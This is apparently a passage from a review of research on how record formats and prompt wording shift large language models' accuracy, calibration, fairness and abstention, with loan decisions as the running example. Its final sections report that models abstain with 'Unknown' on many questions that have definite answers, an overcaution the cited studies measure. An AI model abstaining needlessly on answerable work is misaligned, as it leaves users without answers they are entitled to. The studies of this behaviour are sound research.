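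The average is 41.33%. CSV caused most of the damage. Accuracy on Construct averaged 93.05% with text files and 67.92% with CSV files. Among cases that were right in some formats and wrong in others, CSV had an error rate of up to 91.92%, and statistical tests confirmed that it did worse than text and Markdown. Results with Markdown were much closer to those with text. On MedQA, 2% to 7% of decisions differed between Markdown and text, compared with 14% to 74% between CSV and text.

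The effect of CSV varied widely, however. On Construct, accuracy with CSV fell by 4 points for Google's service, 12 for Anthropic's, 29 for OpenAI's and 56 for Alibaba's. On MedQA, OpenAI's service lost 52 points with CSV, while Alibaba's gained nearly 2. Alibaba's worst result on MedQA was with JSON, a loss of 17 points. Its 56-point loss on Construct is the largest in the body of the paper, although the abstract gives the maximum as 53.63.

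Two formats can produce similar accuracy even when many individual decisions differ. With Anthropic's service on MedQA, accuracy was 55.43% for Markdown and 57.16% for JSON, yet 16.14% of the decisions differed. The 1.73-point gap is the net of gains and losses. If every changed decision switched between right and wrong, about 8.9% of the answers were right only in JSON and 7.2% only in Markdown.

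#### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some of these decisions would have changed even if the format had not. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose its most probable token every time, but repeated runs still disagreed. For 45.33% of cases, the three runs agreed in at least one format and disagreed in at least one other. The paper treats this as a further effect of format. It also means that the services' decisions varied substantially between runs of the same input, and the 41.33% figure is not corrected for that variation.

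Noise causes more disagreements among four decisions than between two. Suppose a service departs from its usual yes or no on 5% of runs, whatever the format. Two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time, and a set of four will contain a disagreement 18.5% of the time. The right baseline for the table is therefore the disagreement among four runs in one format, but the main experiment had only three runs per format. Zhang and colleagues also tried five runs on MedQA and Construct, but they report only that their measures shifted slightly and that the most and least affected services stayed the same.

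OpenAI's results on Construct suggest a different problem. With CSV files, accuracy was about 70%, compared with about 99% for Markdown, and the three runs agreed on only 14% of the records. Ordinary randomness can't produce both CSV figures, because three independent repeats with an average accuracy of 70% would all be right, and so agree, on at least $0.7^3$, or 34%, of the records. The figures fit better with a fault that ruined most of one run but didn't affect the other two. That would also explain the 29.47% in the table, which is about a third of the 86% of records on which the CSV runs disagreed.

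Noise is a poor explanation for the highest figure, Google's 91.60% on the credit card data. Only 36% of those records were stable in some formats and unstable in others, and Google's service was among the steadier ones overall. For one client, a 50-year-old married man with a single late payment, Gemini predicted a default from the Markdown file with 80% confidence and no default from the JSON file with 95% confidence. A figure like 91.60% could come from one format alone pushing the model toward predicting a default for nearly every client, or from many separate changes in both directions. A lender would want to know which, because a general push toward one answer is easier to correct.

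#### What the model actually read

The format may also have changed what text the model received. OpenAI's service extracts a file's contents with a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs. Anthropic's and Google's services parse the file, cut it into pieces and insert the text into the conversation. Alibaba's service does its own conversion. A program that displays a CSV file might cut off a long exam question to fit the column. The model would then answer an incomplete question, which could account for large losses on MedQA.

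Zhang and colleagues tested complete services and left separating the stages to future work. Their results are relevant to a company that uploads CSV files to one of these services, whatever caused them. The results don't show how GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 would respond to the same CSV text in a prompt. All four models are also now old or were never their developers' strongest.

### Putting the record directly in the prompt

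Azime and colleagues pasted loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States into the prompt as text, so no file-reading software was involved. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and finance-specific FinMA families. The formats were JSON, a list, HTML, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and three kinds of sentence. They took each decision from the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers, which avoids the randomness of generated text.

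No format was best for every model and dataset. On the Ghanaian data, one Gemma model did best with phrases like "age is 32, sex is female", and the largest Llama model did best with the natural sentences of LIFT. The finance models did best on the German data when it was written as lists or rigid sentences. On the US data, one Gemma model did best in every format except LIFT. The abstract calls the effect of format significant, but the paper describes the differences as modest once the prompt contained a few worked examples. Rewording the instruction also changed the German results considerably.

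Many of these models were too weak for the comparison to be informative. Given JSON and no examples, most did no better than approving everyone or rejecting everyone, and many gave nearly every applicant the same answer. A model that rejects everyone in every format would pass any test of format stability but be useless to a lender, so stability should be reported together with accuracy.

*Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) tried stronger models on a dataset of 87 patients, where the task is to predict a kidney complication of lupus. The published accuracies correspond to the following numbers of correct predictions out of 18 test patients.

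| Format | GPT-5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 14 | 13 |
| Name and value pairs | 12 | 13 |
| JSON | 14 | 15 |
| Markdown table | 14 | 13 |

The paper concludes that GPT-5 is relatively robust to format and DeepSeek is more sensitive. But for each model, the result in one format differs from the results in the other three by two patients. If only two of DeepSeek's predictions changed between CSV and JSON, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance alone. Both models were largely stable in this test, and 18 patients are too few to show which is more robust.

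Grushina and colleagues made the broadest comparison, ranking five formats by AUROC on 32 datasets without giving the models any worked examples. The table gives each format's average rank, where 1 is best.

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| HTML | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| Name and value pairs | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| Markdown without real names | 3.81 | 3.31 |
| Pairs without real names | 3.62 | 3.81 |

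Most of the spread comes from the two formats that hide the column names, which are not equivalent to the rest. The three formats with real column names are only about half a rank apart, and their order depends on the model. Markdown ranks first for GPT-4o-mini and third for Qwen3-14B.

Ranks don't show how much format affects accuracy. Grushina and colleagues report that format consistently changed AUROC by less than the 0.10 to 0.14 that the larger models gained from having both real column names and a task description. However, their scoring could hide one kind of format effect, because they replace any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so 0.3 becomes 0.7. If a format made a model reverse its ranking of risky and safe borrowers, the score would not change.

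The experiments with text in the prompt therefore give little support for effects as large as those in the file study. Many individual decisions could still have changed, because these experiments compare aggregate scores such as accuracy and AUROC.

### Differences between groups of applicants

The input format could also change which person a model favors. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o had to say which of two patients needed care more urgently. It found no clinical reason to prefer either when given a text file, but when given a CSV file it put Patient A first and cited the patients' jobs.

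To look for a pattern, they took the gap $\mathrm{Sen}_f(g)$ between the highest and lowest rates of favourable decisions across groups $g$, such as combinations of age and job, in each format $f$. They then compared it with the mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of that gap over all formats:

$$\mathrm{FDS}_f(g) = \frac{\mathrm{Sen}_f(g) - \mu_g}{\sigma_g + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. CSV scored up to 2.00 for age and job on the Construct data, where the other formats showed no gap at all. The score doesn't reveal how large the CSV gap was. When the other formats have no gap, a gap of 1 percentage point in CSV gets practically the same score as a gap of 40. (With four formats the score can't exceed 1.73, so more than four values must have entered the calculation.)

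Azime and colleagues report the gap in approval rates between men and women among applicants with a good outcome in the data, a measure they call equality of opportunity. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the gap exceeded 0.10 for some formats on the Ghanaian data. On the US data, one family of models became fairer in some formats and more biased in others after instruction tuning.

Chance could produce results like these. Azime and colleagues also scored a rule that decides at random and so has no preference for either sex. Its gap was 0.38 on the German data and 0.35 on the US data, though only 0.03 on the Ghanaian data. The test sets have between about 120 and 290 applicants, and only a small share are women with a good outcome, so a few people can change the gap a lot. The evidence that format affects fairness is weaker than the evidence that it affects accuracy.

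### Possible causes

Researchers often suggest that models do best with the formats they saw most in training. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions from a large collection of documents, 7 of 11 agents were more accurate with HTML tables than with Markdown. The GPT models did at least as well with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better with Markdown. *OfficeQA Pro* attributes this to differences in training data, and *TeleTables* gives the same reason for why the Llama models did slightly better with Markdown when most other models did best with HTML. Neither paper's results test this explanation, and the 7-of-11 split is weak evidence of any overall preference. If a coin toss decided each agent's better format, HTML would still win at least 7 of 11 times in 27% of such studies.

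*Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) reports a more direct test using GRAB, a system that adds a separate channel for table structure to the small model Qwen3-4B. Performance fell when the format changed only at test time, most clearly on one dataset after a switch to CSV. Training separate versions of GRAB on Markdown and on CSV removed most of the loss and left performance on the two formats fairly close. The mismatch between training and test formats therefore caused more of the loss than CSV itself. GRAB is an extreme case because its specialised training covered only one format at a time. A general-purpose model has seen all the common formats and may lose less performance when the format changes.

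A second explanation is that writing a table as a line of text separates entries that belong together. For a question about the number of plants in Algeria, *TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token, with a map of the entries that a person would look at. Attention was more concentrated on those entries when the model was given the table as an image than when it was given the table as text. This is only one illustrative question, and it doesn't show that the difference in attention caused better answers.

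The accuracy figures from Kwok and colleagues give limited support. On one set of table questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.8% with images, 72.2% with JSON and 71.2% with Markdown. On two harder sets, images beat the best text format by only 1 or 2 points. The text formats also differed little from each other. JSON and Markdown were 1 point apart on two sets and 6 points apart on the third, where Markdown did better, and each score had an uncertainty of about 3 points. *TeleTables* found that text did better than images with a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with images.

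A format might also make some fields more prominent than others. Zhang and colleagues had each service list up to ten facts from the file in support of its decision, and compared the kinds of facts between formats. In 25.14% of cases the lists had little in common, and in 63.56% of those the decision changed as well. For the 50-year-old client, the listed reasons changed from late payment and card balance in Markdown to age, sex and marital status in JSON. But a model that reaches a different decision will naturally list different reasons, so it's unclear from the lists which changed first. The reasons a model lists also may not match how it decided.

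To find the influential fields without relying on the models' own explanations, Azime and colleagues replaced parts of a record with values from other records and measured how the model's answer changed. On the US data, the loan's identification number strongly influenced the answers, although it should have no bearing on credit. Results for the other countries varied from model to model, and the researchers call the experiment inconclusive.

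The distance between a field's name and its value would be easier to test. A researcher could write the loan record as CSV with one field per line:

```
field,value
loan_amount_usd,12000
purpose,debt consolidation
years_employed,5
debt_to_income_pct,14.3
credit_score,712
```

This is still CSV and contains the same facts, but each name is now next to its value. If distance causes the errors, models should do about as well with this version as with JSON, and its advantage over ordinary CSV should grow with the number of fields. If models do equally badly with both CSV versions, distance is not the main problem.

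## How confidence and calibration scores move with the prompt

Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applications written as prose. It gives every decision a confidence of 0.90 and gets 85% of them right, so its ECE is 0.05. When the same applications arrive as CSV, it still gives every decision 0.90 but gets only 75% right, and its ECE rises to 0.15. ECE rose because accuracy fell and confidence didn't fall with it. The two ECEs alone wouldn't show this, because higher confidence at the same accuracy could also have raised ECE to 0.15.

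The table compares this case with two others.

| Case | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.90 | 85% | 0.05 |
| Accuracy falls | 0.90 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Confidence rises | 1.00 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Both fall | 0.80 | 75% | 0.05 |

A fall in accuracy and a rise in confidence give the same ECE here. When accuracy and confidence both fall by 10 points, ECE stays at 0.05 despite a large practical change. With a deferral threshold of 0.85, the model would decide every application written in prose and defer every one formatted as CSV.

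Mean confidence minus accuracy is easier to split into parts. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, call this difference the confidence bias. Between two formats it changes by

$$\Delta\text{bias} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}.$$

In the opening case, bias rises by 0 − (−0.10) = 0.10, entirely because accuracy fell. If a model is overconfident throughout, as in the table, its bias equals its ECE. If it is underconfident, losing accuracy can improve its ECE. For example, if a model's confidence stays at 0.80 while its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, its ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05. Researchers need ECE as well as bias, because overconfidence on some records can cancel underconfidence on others and bring the bias to zero.

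In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on four sets of questions with four prompt styles, including one with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. ECE fell as accuracy rose, both for token probabilities and for verbalized confidence. This would be expected if models report similarly high confidence on easy and hard questions. The comparison pools models, datasets and prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern came from the prompts.

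### Holding the answer fixed

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang held models' answers fixed to test whether confidence itself changes with the prompt. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of short-answer questions, for 20 model-dataset combinations. Each model first answered a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and whether the guess was correct. They then placed the same guess after different text and measured the probability that the model assigned to the guess's tokens in each case. Accuracy can't change in this design, so any change in a calibration score comes from confidence.

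The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Mean confidence rose almost fivefold from the bare question to the original prompt, but average ECE hardly changed. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt, and the errors happened to be about equally large. The ranking of answers by confidence also changed, and AUROC rose in every combination.

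A shift like this can reverse a comparison between two kinds of confidence. Verbalized confidence, which the design kept constant, had an average AUROC of 0.702. It therefore scored higher than token confidence measured after the bare question, but lower than token confidence measured after the original prompt. The gap in ECE between the two kinds averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the text changed that gap by 0.287 on average. The better-calibrated kind changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where sampling error could not explain either result.

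Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. When Kim and Kang added it to the plain question, mean token confidence rose from 0.185 to 0.562 and AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well barely changed AUROC. A likely reason for the rise is that models often answer a plain question with a full sentence, so a one-word reply has a low probability even when it is correct. Token confidence would then partly measure how likely the model is to reply in one word.

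The effect was usually much smaller when the models chose among lettered options, a format closer to a loan decision coded 1 or 0. The change of text moved the ECE gap by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B, the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to defer, it moved the gap by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

A common way to correct poor calibration is to fit a curve that converts confidence into a probability of being right. Kim and Kang fitted such curves to answers given after one text and applied them to answers given after the other. The Brier scores were about 0.32 in both directions, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. Curves fitted and applied after the same text scored 0.20 and 0.17. A less flexible type of curve did equally badly in one direction, but in the other its Brier score rose only about a third as much. A lender who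 changes the prompt should therefore refit the curve and any deferral threshold.

### Adapting the design to records

The fixed-answer design suits tests of serialization because it separates causes that ECE mixes. A researcher would take a model's decision from a prose record, place it after the JSON version of that record, and measure the model's confidence in that decision. The instruction, the decision and its grade stay the same, and only the layout of the record changes.

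The researcher also has to allow for a model's tendency to give an answer more confidence after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang compared two answers to each question, produced by the same model under two prompts. After the prompt that had produced one of the answers, that answer scored 0.187 higher than the other on average. After the bare question, the two scores differed by only 0.008. Decisions made from prose could therefore lose confidence after JSON simply because a different prompt produced them.

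Scoring the decisions from each format in both formats deals with this, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Decisions made from | Accuracy | Mean confidence read after prose | Mean confidence read after JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 80% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| JSON | 70% | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Suppose a model is overconfident throughout, with an ECE of 0.10 in prose and 0.20 in JSON. If the researcher changes the format first and keeps the prose decisions, ECE falls by 0.05, and switching to the JSON decisions then raises it by 0.15. If the researcher switches the decisions first, ECE rises by 0.06, and changing the format then raises it by another 0.04. The effect of format on confidence is therefore −0.05 or +0.04, depending on the order, and averages close to zero. Almost all of the increase comes from the less accurate JSON decisions, but a researcher who tried only one order would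 have reported a format effect on confidence.

For decisions with two options, the researcher can simply measure the probability of "approve" in each format, as a share of the total for "approve" and "reject", whichever option the model chose. Token probabilities also contain a little noise. When Kim and Kang scored identical answers in different batches, the results differed by at most 0.010.

Measuring verbalized confidence takes another step because the model has to write it. Kim and Kang inserted an answer as if the model had already given it, then had the model add only the probability. When the inserted answer was the model's own, average stated confidence changed by at most 0.022, so the procedure itself has little effect. The answer's wording had a larger effect. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than an alternative correct form.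 A format test should therefore supply the same answer string in every format, rather than "approve" after prose and "1" after JSON.

### Changes that come from the measuring software

Some changes in a calibration score come from the software that reads the model's replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found several such changes in their own tests of small open models. Their main results cover five models, five datasets and five versions of the prompt, with 500 examples for each of the 125 combinations. The version they call `format_change` asks the model to think step by step on reasoning tasks and changes the instruction about the form of the reply on classification tasks, but it doesn't convert the data to another layout.

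#### Confidence that the software cannot read

After each answer, Karmakar and Chatterjee used the same wording to ask the model for its confidence as a decimal. A program then searched the reply for a number. The table shows how often it found one for Mistral-7B under two versions of the original question.

| Dataset | Question with an explicit instruction | Question followed by "The answer is:" |
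|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 4.6% | 100.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 20.6% | 100.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 42.4% | 95.2% |

On the film reviews, the program could read a confidence in only one of 500 replies (0.2%) when the prompt asked for a decimal, so an ECE for that version would be calculated from a single confidence value. Asking for a percentage instead raised the share to 32%. Karmakar and Chatterjee leave a combination out of their averages for stated confidence when the program can read fewer than 80% of replies. At 80%, the unread fifth could still move the mean confidence by as much as 0.20.

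The same failure could affect a test of input formats, for example if a model replied to a JSON record with more JSON when the program could read only a bare number. The ECEs for different formats would then be computed on different records. The share of readable replies should appear beside each ECE, and the formats should be compared only on records that gave a readable number in every format.

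#### Two definitions of token confidence

Suppose a model must answer A or B. It gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over openings such as "The" or "Looking". Its confidence in A is 0.30 if the researcher uses the raw probability, and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 if the researcher counts only the permitted answers:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{raw}} = P(\text{A}), \qquad \hat{p}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}.$$

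Switching between raw and normalized probabilities changed ECE by 0.149 on average over the 125 combinations. The largest change was for Mistral-7B on film reviews, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones. Part of the average change arose because Karmakar and Chatterjee had used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to mark it. With a single rule for both, the average change fell to 0.114. The median was 0.017, since most combinations hardly changed and a minority with very large changes raised the average.

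The size of the difference also depended on the prompt. In the original analysis, it averaged 0.247 for prompts with worked examples and 0.085 for prompts that moved the instruction. Changing the input format could have a similar effect. If a JSON record made the model more likely to start its reply with a brace but left its preference for "1" over "0" unchanged, the raw probability of "1" would fall while normalized confidence stayed the same. Also reporting the total probability of the permitted answers would show that the form of the reply had changed.

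#### Accuracy lost in marking

A marking program can also cause the kind of fall in accuracy that raises ECE in the opening example, by missing correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, the average accuracy of the five models dropped from 79.6% to 14.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The program accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter, but most replies put the letter inside a sentence. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised accuracy to 75.5%. Making the models add a single letter at the end raised it to 80.8%.

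A loss that remains after such repairs may come from something other than the layout of the data. Karmakar and Chatterjee report that moving the instruction away from a short text lowered accuracy in classifying film reviews and news topics by 6 to 47 points, in all ten combinations of model and dataset. It made little difference on the two reasoning datasets. Their printed templates for the reasoning tasks differ in wording as well as order, so if the classification templates do too, position may not explain the whole loss.

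### Averages that hide large swings

ECE and AUROC describe a whole set of answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose a measure that follows each question across prompts. For question $i$, they take the standard deviation $\mathrm{SD}_i$ of the model's confidence over all prompts that led to the same answer. They then average over $N$ questions:

$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}_i.$$

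The researchers tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". A score of 1 means that confidence never changed. Nine of the ten methods averaged at least 0.93 on every dataset. Verbalized confidence scored 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they changed the request for confidence, for example by asking for a phrase such as "highly likely" instead of a number.

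These high scores seem to conflict with the jump from 0.149 to 0.732 that Kim and Kang measured, probably because the prompts differ. All ten wordings ask for a short answer or for the answer alone, while Kim and Kang's bare question asked for neither. When Kim and Kang compared two prompts that both asked for a short guess, the ECE gap between verbalized and token confidence moved by 0.113 instead of 0.287, and any change in which kind had the lower ECE was within sampling error. Confidence therefore appears more stable when the prompts are more alike.

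A high average score can also hide extreme cases. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model gave the same answer under all ten wordings, but its stated confidence was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. The standard deviation was 0.5, the largest possible. If one question in ten had this spread and the rest had none, the score would still be 0.95. For a loan test, the share of applicants whose confidence crosses the deferral threshold when the wording changes would be easier to interpret than this average.

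The measure also leaves out some of the most informative cases, because it keeps only the prompts whose answer matches the default prompt's. These were 64% of prompts on the dataset with the most changed answers and 88% on the one with the fewest. Where a new prompt changed the answer, the model was probably less certain to begin with. A study of input formats would therefore need to report the flip rate alongside the score. It would also need to report AUROC, since a model that always stated 70% confidence would get a perfect score.

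### Census records and two kinds of question

All of these experiments used questions or short texts. Cruz and colleagues had earlier tested calibration on structured records with folktexts, a software package that turns US census data into prompts. They gave 17 models ten facts, such as age and occupation, about each of 160,000 people and asked whether the person earned more than \$50,000. One version of the prompt offered two lettered options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. The other asked the model to state the probability as a number.

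These risk scores estimate the chance that a person has a high income, and the person's actual income doesn't depend on the prompt. Any change in ECE between prompts therefore comes entirely from the scores, unlike in the opening example, where a new format could change which loan decisions were right.

The table shows four of the 17 models. AUROC here compares high earners with low earners.

| Model | ECE, lettered options | ECE, number | AUROC, lettered options | AUROC, number |
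|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Asking for a number lowered ECE for eight of the nine instruction-tuned models and five of the eight base models. With lettered options, instruction-tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1, even though ten facts about a person can't determine their income. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B had a confidence bias of +0.22, while its base version was underconfident by 0.07. A lower ECE didn't always mean a more useful score. Gemma 2B's ECE fell by more than half, but its numbers no longer distinguished high earners from low earners at all.

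The comparison changes both the question and how the researchers read confidence, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't test the layout of the record. Cruz and colleagues wrote every person's record as a bulleted list of short sentences such as "Age is: 50 years old." They cite earlier work that compared several layouts and found that this simple one worked best.

### What the evidence covers for records

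In each of the four main studies, something other than the layout of the data changed.

| Source | What changed | What kept the same layout |
|---|---|---|
| *Same Answer, Different Confidence* | Instruction and labels before the answer | The question |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Instruction, worked examples and requested reply | The text or question |
| Xia and colleagues | Wording of the instruction | The question |
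| Cruz and colleagues | Lettered options or a number | The census record |

Some later work varies the layout but mostly addresses other questions. Grushina and colleagues compared formats by predictive performance, and Azime and colleagues compared them by both performance and fairness. Multi-Format Agreement, a method for questions about tables, is more relevant because it uses agreement between formats as a sign of confidence. Gemini judged the same bank client differently in Markdown and JSON, but this single case provides little evidence about calibration.

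The software problems apply most directly to serialization, because they concern the reply and can occur with any input. The finding that token confidence depends on the preceding text also applies in principle, since the record is part of that text, but the size of the shift does not. Most of the shift that Kim and Kang found came from the instruction, which a format test would hold constant, and the shift was small for most models when the options were labeled with letters. Format could have a negligible effect on one model's calibration and a large effect on another's.

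Researchers could measure how a record's format affects calibration with existing tools. *Configuring prompts* in folktexts now includes options for the format of the record, the order of its fields and the connector between a field's name and its value, and a folktexts notebook shows the same census row written in several ways. If researchers ran the income task and changed only the format option, the people, their incomes and the question would stay the same. Any change in ECE would then come from the record's layout, provided the software read the replies equally well in each format.

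## How abstention rates move with the prompt

A lender that wants a model to defer has to give it a way to do so, such as a third option next to "approve" and "reject", but offering that option can cause many abstentions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. Every question had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The researchers call this abstention inflation.

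The share of "Unknown" answers depended on the model and the questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose "Unknown" for 15% of the questions in FOLIO, a set written in ordinary English. GPT-5.4 nano chose it for 69% of the questions in FLD, a set of synthetic logic puzzles.

### Abstaining on questions that have an answer

The fall in accuracy makes the third option look harmful, but accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer. The table separates them.

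| Options offered | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False | 79.4% | 20.6% | not possible |
| True, False, Unknown | 59.5% | 6.0% | 34.5% |

With the third option, the models gave up about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones per 100 questions. They were right on 91% of the questions they still answered, compared with 79% of all questions without the option. Suppose the reviewer is always right and an error costs as much as four reviews, which puts the deferral threshold at 75%. Without the third option, the errors on 100 questions cost as much as 82 reviews. With it, the errors cost as much as 24 reviews and the abstentions 34.5, for a total of about 59. The third option saves money whenever an error costs more than about 2.4 reviews.

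To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues repeated the abstained questions without "Unknown". The models got 66.1% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model either knows an answer or tosses a coin, the share $\alpha$ that it knows follows from

$$0.661 = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.32.$$

On this reading, the models could answer about a third of the questions they abstained on and would have guessed on the rest. But the 66.1% could also arise if the models were about 66% sure of each of those questions, in which case a threshold of 75% would justify every abstention.

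GPT-5.4 nano's abstentions on FLD look mostly justified, although the paper treats them as its clearest case against genuine uncertainty. The model got 61.9% of the questions right without the option to abstain, then abstained on 69.4% when given it. For two-way questions, the formula suggests that a model with 61.9% accuracy knew about 24% of the answers and guessed the other 76%. The model later got 52.5% of the abstained questions right, which is no better than chance. The case for needless abstention is stronger elsewhere. In one combination of model and dataset, the model got 83.4% of the abstained questions right.

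Adding "Unknown" also changes what the question means. If the only options are "True" and "False", the prompt implies that the statements determine the answer, so a model that finds no proof of the conclusion can infer that it is false. If "Unknown" is also an option, a missing proof may mean that the statements don't determine the answer. The models' answers reflected this. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the questions where it was correct. When the researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the question was unanswerable, the models gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time. "Refer to a loan officer" doesn't have this double meaning, so the effect on a loan decision could be smaller or larger.

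Adding "Unknown" to exam questions with four options had little effect, and abstention rates were at most 7.4%. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast with the logic questions, because GPT-5.4 nano got only 50.6% of one set of exam questions right yet abstained on just 5.6% of them. The exam questions differ from the logic questions in both subject and number of options, so either could be the cause. A loan decision has two outcomes, like a true/false question, but its subject differs from those of the exam and logic questions.

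Training a model to follow instructions may affect abstention less in larger models. In the Gemma 4 family, it raised abstention in the two smallest models but made little difference in the 26- and 31-billion-parameter versions.

### New names for the same options

The researchers also changed how the choices were labeled without changing the choices themselves. In one test, they replaced "True", "False" and "Unknown" with A, B and C and kept the rest of the prompt identical. In another, they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The table shows how much each change moved the abstention rate, in percentage points.

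| Change | Average shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Unknown" | 34.5 | 69.4 |
| Letters instead of words | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| An unrelated word instead of "Unknown" | 2.5 | 6.2 |

Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. The abstention rate therefore depended heavily on which options were available but barely on their names. According to one model's output, it would pick "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that models may be imitating the surface pattern of abstention. A simpler explanation is that the models inferred the third option's purpose from the other two, "True" and "False".

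The overall abstention rate barely changed, but individual decisions were less stable. When the researchers repeated the abstained questions three times with the same prompt, the models abstained all three times on 66% of them. A single repeat would therefore have reversed between 13% and 34% of the abstentions, depending on how evenly the instability was spread. The switch to letters could have changed many decisions without moving the rate, if changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The paper's test would not detect this because it compares only the number of changes in each direction.

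Other scores can depend heavily on how a prompt presents the options. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models for social bias in 22 layouts, which combined 11 ways of presenting the options with two orders for the answer and its explanation. On the four scores examined, layout accounted for 54% to 91% of the variance in the median case. With 22 layouts and five runs of each, chance alone would account for about 19%.

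The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a small effect can account for a large share of the variance. One model's age-bias score, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.000 to 0.111 across layouts. If repeated runs agree closely, a shift that small can account for most of the variation, and so could a 6-point shift in abstention.

### Claims made earlier in the conversation

Wording matters more when it adds a claim. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had four open models answer research questions without sources. They then put each model's own wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages. In one condition, the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, so abstaining was often sensible.

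Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points when the conversation included an earlier assistant reply that confidently gave a wrong answer, compared with a conversation without that reply. Of the 383 questions Gemma abstained on without the reply, it gave the supplied wrong answer to 160 when the reply was included. When a user instead claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5 but hardly changed for Gemma. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

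The user's version changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once. Replies that the model couldn't confirm the claim counted as abstentions, so part of the 41.3 points may come from the request for confirmation. When the passages did contain the answer, insistence raised gpt-oss's abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3% and lowered its accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%.

A faithful conversion from prose to JSON adds no such claim, so these figures don't predict the size of a format effect. But a careless prose template can add one. For example, describing a debt-to-income ratio as "only 14.3%" implies a judgement about the applicant that the JSON version lacks.

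### The spread between models

Differences between models give a scale for judging these shifts. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 questions based on Arctic research, each with four answers and an option to abstain. When the right answer was listed, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. It was about 6% for the two Gemini models and 36% to 49% for the three Claude models.

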